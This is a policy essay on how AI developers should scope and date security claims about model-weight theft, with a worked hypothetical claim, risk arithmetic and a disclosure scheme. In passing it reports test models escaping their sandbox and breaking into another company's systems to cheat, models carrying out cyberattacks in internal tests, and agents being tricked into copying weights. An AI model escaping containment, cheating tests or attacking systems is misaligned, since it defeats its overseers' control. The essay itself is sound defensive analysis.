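AI can also strengthen the defence. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. In an August 2026 letter, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also argued that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic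 Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

The December discoveries gave defenders a head start if no adversary had already made them. The cryptographer Matthew Green had argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old systems and can test the new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Defenders' advantage over attackers depends on how quickly they act on what they find. Suppose attackers need 30 days to write an exploit after a supplier publishes a fix. A company that installs the fix in 14 days is safe from that exploit. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 12 days. It can avoid this exposure by installing fixes within two days, but finding more flaws won't help if each fix still takes two weeks to install.

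Attackers can also automate how they adapt to defences. The Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that AI currently favours attackers in software security and may do so for some time. A frontier developer is better placed than most organisations because it can use its strongest model on its own defences before releasing the model. That advantage shrinks if a rival state has a model of similar strength.

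### Dating a claim and deciding when to test again

A security claim should state when the developer gathered the evidence and which AI tools the developer assumed attackers had. Otherwise, the "individual hackers" in a claim like "Our defences stop individual hackers" could be people with the tools of 2024 or people with teams of AI agents.

The claim also needs an expiry date that allows for sudden progress. Suppose a developer projects from the trend in AI hacking ability that attackers will be able to beat its defences in 12 months. If attackers get a model seven months ahead of the trend, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview, the defences will last only five months. If the model is 13 months ahead, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the defences will already have failed. An expiry date five months away would therefore be early enough only for the central estimate.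 Common Criteria certificates, by comparison, can stay listed for five years.

Nobody can predict a mathematical discovery when setting an expiry date, so some events should trigger an immediate review. These include the release of a much stronger model, a new public attack tool and the disclosure of a weakness in something the defence relies on. NIST already had a timetable for retiring older cryptography, and Soghoian reports that it is now preparing a faster one.

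When a developer retests, it should give the testers the strongest AI tools that the attackers covered by its claim could plausibly have. For a claim about individual hackers, the developer could ask someone with modest skills to attack using a publicly available agent framework, and see how far they get.

If the defence fails the new test, the developer's options depend on what the defence was protecting. CIRG recommends building systems so that their owners can replace a cryptographic scheme quickly. A developer can build misuse filters the same way, but it can't take back weights that someone has already copied. It therefore has to retest the defences around its weights early enough to finish stronger ones before attackers catch up. Encryption has to last even longer, for as long as a recorded copy of the encrypted weights would still be worth decrypting.

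## What a safety claim should say about its adversary

Almost any AI developer could publish the claim "Our model weights are secure against sophisticated attackers." Readers can't tell whether it covers a ten-person criminal group or an intelligence service, whether "attackers" includes the developer's own engineers, or how anyone checked. If the weights were stolen, the developer could always say that the thief was more sophisticated than the attackers it had meant.

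*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a review of research on AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, applies a stricter rule. It summarises each safety result in a fixed template and marks the claim as incomplete if any field is missing, instead of guessing what the researchers meant. The same rule would suit claims about safeguards.

### Eleven entries and the failures they prevent

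| Entry | What the developer should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Which model, which copies and what else the claim protects | A company with strong security for its weights and weak security for its research secrets calls itself "SL4" |
| Scope | Which attackers the claim covers and which it leaves out | A footnote removes the employees with the most access, while the main text still lists "internal employees" |
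| Resources | The attackers' people, money, time, skill, knowledge and access | "State attackers" could mean a $10 million operation or a $1 billion one |
| Insiders and suppliers | Whose staff count as insiders | Readers disagree about whether a cloud provider's technicians are in scope |
| Attempts | How many operations the claim allows for, and over what period | Defences that stop nine operations in ten face ten of them |
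| AI | Which AI tools attackers have, and whether an AI system can itself be the attacker | A claim about hackers and spies leaves out an AI agent that escapes from a test |
| Success | What an attacker must achieve to make the claim false | The developer calls a partial theft a near miss |
| Strongest attacker tested | Who attacked, with what resources and with what result | Readers mistake a bug bounty for a test against a state |
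| Reasoning | Why the test result applies to the attackers in scope | Nobody can find the weak step in the argument |
| Dates | When the developer gathered the evidence and when the claim expires | Attackers improve, but the claim stays on the website |
| Stronger attackers | Who, if anyone, has agreed to deal with attackers out of scope | The company and the government each rely on the other |

A safety claim should define its scope by what attackers can do, not who they are, as the NRC's 2007 rule on the design basis threat does. If an AI developer excludes "states", it also excludes a clumsy state operation that any criminal group could match. Limits on people, money and time should also apply to all participants together. Otherwise a crime syndicate that bribes an engineer can fall between two entries, as it could under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

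An AI system can attack without any human planning it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. Anthropic has disclosed that three of its own models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE.

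Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes harm that people intend. A company that publishes one safety claim about harm from people and another about harm from models should say which claim covers an outsider who tricks the company's own AI agent into copying the weights.

A safety claim should also define success, because a theft has several stages. An attacker might enter the network, reach a server that handles the weights, read them and take a copy. RAND counts any step closer to the weights as a success, while a developer might count only a complete copy. Wang and colleagues say researchers should report the furthest stage that an attack demonstrably reached, which works under either definition.

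The developer should describe its testers as fully as its attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) does this for an automated attacker that tampers with what an AI agent reads. The attacker can change either a single input, such as a search result, or a set of unprotected files, and it can query the target a limited number of times. It sometimes sees the target's full record of work, which most outsiders could not see. But it can't change privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions to the agent. An agent that withstands GPT-Red has therefore not been tested against an insider who can edit those instructions.

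Published research mostly concerns weak attackers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) looked at 77 papers that describe attacks on AI agents and state the attacker's access to the model. The attacker can only send queries in 51.9% of them and needs no access at all in another 27.3%. These papers are good evidence that weak attackers can succeed, but a defence that passes the same tests might still fail against an insider.

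A safety claim should also state the testers' incentives. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the contractors who test the safeguards earn a bonus for getting past them. They are not allowed to own shares in the developer, because a shareholder could gain if the attack failed and the model was cleared for release.

An AI developer can state what it will do about attackers it doesn't expect to stop, and it should say so if no government agency has agreed to stop them. The NRC did something similar when some people who commented on its 2007 rule wanted a clear line between the operator's responsibilities and the government's. It replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that guards would keep resisting a stronger force, though less effectively.

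### A complete claim about weight theft

Suppose a hypothetical developer keeps the weights of its best model at three sites, one of which it rents from a cloud provider. Its defences are at about RAND's SL3. Its complete claim might read:

> From 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, we expect our defences to stop most attempts by in-scope attackers to take a usable copy of our best model's weights from any of our three sites. The claim does not cover our research secrets. Attackers are in scope if together they have up to ten experienced professionals, six months and $1 million for one operation. They may know our system's design and use any AI model on public sale on 1 December. They may include one insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to our systems or buildings, whether employed by us, a contractor or our cloud provider. The claim excludes attackers with greater resources, two or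 more insiders working together, the four administrators who can change every control, anyone who tampered with our chips before delivery, and our own AI agents when no human attacker directs them. We assume that in-scope attackers will attempt no more than four operations in this period. We estimate that each has a 5% chance of success, so four would give a 19% chance of at least one theft. The strongest attackers we tested our defences against were ten outside professionals with six months and $1.2 million. They carried out 12 operations, all with our design documents and six with a researcher's account. They took no weights, but twice reached a server that handles unencrypted weights. We think the result applies to in-scope attackers because an outside group would need about five months to reach the position from which our testers started. We will review the claim early if a much stronger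 AI model or a relevant new attack becomes public. No government agency has agreed to stop out-of-scope attackers. If we detect such an attacker, we will try to stop the theft and alert the national cybersecurity agency.

This is far less reassuring than "secure", because readers now learn that the developer sees about a one in five chance of theft within six months. The evidence behind the claim also varies.

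| Part of the claim | Basis | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The testers took no weights in 12 operations | Test | The operations were short |
| One dishonest researcher would probably fail | Test and expert judgement | Testers had a researcher's account, but not a researcher's friendships or years of inside knowledge |
| One dishonest cloud technician would probably fail | Expert judgement | The provider allowed a review of its design but no mock attack |
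| Each operation has a 5% chance of success | Expert judgement | The tests alone allow a much higher figure |
| Outsiders need five months to reach the testers' starting position | Expert judgement | Better AI tools could shorten this |
| Attackers will attempt no more than four operations | Assumption | The developer can't count attackers it hasn't noticed |
| The three sites hold every copy | Assumption | A search of company storage found no others, but it didn't cover every device |

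The 5% estimate matters most. Twelve failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 22%. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in four operations would be 63%, so the developer relies on its experts' 5% estimate to bring the figure down to 19%. To show by testing alone that the rate is below 5%, it would need 59 operations without a theft, which would cost $5.9 million at about $100,000 each.

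Even 59 such tests would leave a gap between the tested attacker and the claimed one. The testers spent about two weeks and $100,000 on each operation, while a real group could put six months and $1 million into one. The developer answers that the testers had a head start. That is a good argument about outside hackers, because the head start replaces work the testers had no time to do. It is much weaker for a group that begins with a bribed insider and can wait six months for an engineer to make a mistake.

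Testers twice reached an unencrypted server, which is worrying because they may only have needed more time. The developer would probably learn more from a few long operations than from dozens of short ones.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of reasoning as a separate step called "substitution", in which a developer supports a claim about the real world with a claim about a test. Each substitution needs a side-claim that the test resembles the real situation closely enough. In the example, the side-claim is that the testers' head start makes up for their shorter operations, and stating it lets a reviewer challenge it directly.

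### When another safety claim depends on this one

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues holds only if no outsider is both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Stealing the weights is one way to remove them, so the rewritten claim can serve as a more precise condition.

Suppose, as in the invented example for misuse safeguards, that the model adds 20 expected deaths a year with its safeguards and 380 without them. The developer's threshold is 30. It thinks one thief in ten would publish the weights, which would make the safeguards useless. By the end of the six months, the expected number of added deaths a year is then

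20 + 360 × 0.1 × chance of theft.

| Chance that one operation succeeds | Chance of theft in four operations | Expected added deaths a year | Below the threshold of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 23 | Yes |
| 5% (the experts' estimate) | 19% | 27 | Yes |
| 15% | 48% | 37 | No |
| 22% (the upper limit from the tests) | 63% | 43 | No |

The model is safe enough to release only if each operation has less than about an 8% chance of success. The tests can't establish that, so the case for releasing the model depends on the experts who reviewed its security.

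If a thief publishes the weights, the estimate rises to 380, and the developer can only warn the authorities and help potential victims prepare.

The developer may also lose the evidence for its safety claim without knowing whether anyone has stolen anything. For example, someone might find a flaw in its encryption, or the claim might expire before new tests are ready. Safety engineers call such problems defeaters, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) defines as factors, conditions or events that weaken or invalidate a safety claim. In these cases, the conclusion about misuse may still be true, but the developer can no longer support it.

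Chip certification offers one way to respond. Under the European Commission's rules for its Common Criteria scheme, a change in threats can require a new assessment of an unchanged product. If the product fails, the certifier withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The AI developer could likewise stop using the rented site and issue a new claim for the other two.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *Declare and Justify*: they want regulators to be able to halt AI development if a developer doesn't adequately justify the assumptions behind its safety tests. Goemans and colleagues recommend a plan for revising the safety case and, in an emergency, taking the system offline. They warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. It is therefore better to set the consequences in advance, such as closing the rented site if the estimated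 chance per operation rises above 8%.

A safety claim that covers only smaller attackers is still true if a state steals the weights with a $50 million operation. But the state might lose its copy or pass it on, and the estimate of 27 deaths does not allow for that. The safety case should therefore repeat in its conclusion, where decision-makers will see it, that the claim excludes such states.

### Objections to stating the adversary

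Publishing the scope might guide attackers, which is why nuclear regulators keep the size of the attacking force secret. A criminal group that reads about a $1 million limit could try to raise more money, but money doesn't by itself reveal a way in, and an intelligence service already knows it exceeds the limit. Details of untested routes are more dangerous. If the developer announced that nobody had tested the night technicians at a named data centre, it would tell criminals whom to bribe. Barnett and Thiergart say developers should publish their assumptions unless that could alert malicious actors to new methods of attack. Here, the developer can publish the kinds of attacker it excludes and keep names and routes private.

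As critics point out, a single scale hides differences between attackers. RAND's OC3, for example, groups criminal gangs with lone employees. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) instead describes attackers separately by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. It doesn't rank goals, since wanting to steal data makes an attacker neither stronger nor weaker than wanting to disrupt a service.

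Separate entries make claims harder to compare, because one company may be better at stopping insiders and another at stopping hackers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests common templates and terms for claims, evidence and defeaters, which would help. A developer can still give an OC class as shorthand if it also says which attackers in that class it can't stop.

No tester available to a company can fully imitate a top state service, however the safety claim is worded. Goemans and colleagues note that a state may have private data on software flaws and could use it to get more out of a model than evaluators can. They suggest allowing a wide safety margin, though nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how wide it should be. The developer should mark any part of a state attack that it can't test as "untested", so that a government can see where its own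 testers are most needed.

Precise figures can also give false confidence. Goemans and colleagues prefer a qualitative risk threshold because a number would imply more rigour than current methods can provide, but Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

The objection applies to the 5%, but not to figures such as "ten people and $1 million", which define the attacker and don't measure anything. If the experts' estimates ranged from 2% to 15%, the expected number of added deaths would range from 23 to 37, on both sides of the threshold. The developer should publish the whole range and admit that its experts disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release. Readers would not learn of that disagreement from a qualitative label such as "low risk" alone.

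The most serious objection is that asking developers to list excluded attackers encourages them to exclude some. The EU code already gives companies a reason to leave states out of their Security Goals. But companies also exclude strong attackers without saying so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, compared its members' thresholds for AI that helps with cyberattacks and found that they mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones, who may be able to do the greatest harm. If an exclusion is explicit, a regulator or customer can at least dispute it.

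Still, a completed form could make a bad exclusion look justified. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a completed checklist can't show that the evidence supports the claim, and recommends independent assessment when the consequences are severe or an institution's incentives threaten credible review. Both conditions apply to a frontier developer that excludes state attackers. The developer should have to give a reason for each exclusion, and someone outside the company should be able to reject that reason.

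### A public summary and a confidential annex

Common Criteria has a useful rule about what a company may withhold. The makers of certified products write a "security target", which describes the product and what it should withstand. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *ST sanitising for publication* (2006) lets them remove proprietary design details from the public version, but the threats and assumptions "cannot be reduced". Readers need these to understand what the evaluation covered. The certification body must approve the public version.

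Nuclear regulators publish less about the attacker. NRC (2022) revised its guidance on the design basis threat but released it only to affected licence holders and to people with clearance and a need to know. Critics of the 2007 rule had complained that the NRC could change the details without telling the public. The NRC answered that the secret documents were guidance, not binding rules, and that people had been able to comment on the number of attackers and their weapons without seeing the documents. That is true, but those people could not tell whether the NRC's own figures were reasonable.

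AI developers should follow Common Criteria on scope and the NRC on details that would help an attacker. For the hypothetical developer, the division might look like this:

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential annex for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The model and the number of sites | Locations and a register of every copy |
| Attackers | Every kind in and out of scope, with limits on their resources | Suppliers' names and the access each group of staff has |
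| Estimates | The full range and its basis | Each expert's estimate and any secret intelligence behind it |
| Tests | The testers' resources, starting access and results | Methods, routes and flaws that the developer hasn't fixed |
| Reasoning | Each main step, marked as test, judgement or assumption | The detailed evidence |
| Dates and stronger attackers | Everything except emergency contacts | The emergency plan |

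Anthropic already divides its risk reports in a similar way. It redacts text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. It shows the redacted text to an internal team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. This review gives readers some protection against a company that hides embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous.

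Outside reviewers with access to confidential material can publish critical findings without revealing it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a company that shares material voluntarily can also stop sharing it, so a regulator should have its own right to see the annex. CSIS similarly recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limits for auditors to check them, without publishing instructions for misuse.

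The public summary must never claim more than the annex supports. If the annex records that nobody has tested the defences against the cloud provider's technicians, the summary can't describe the weights as "protected against insiders". It can state that the developer has tested its defences against its own researchers but not against its suppliers' staff, which warns customers without revealing to an attacker which data centre to target.
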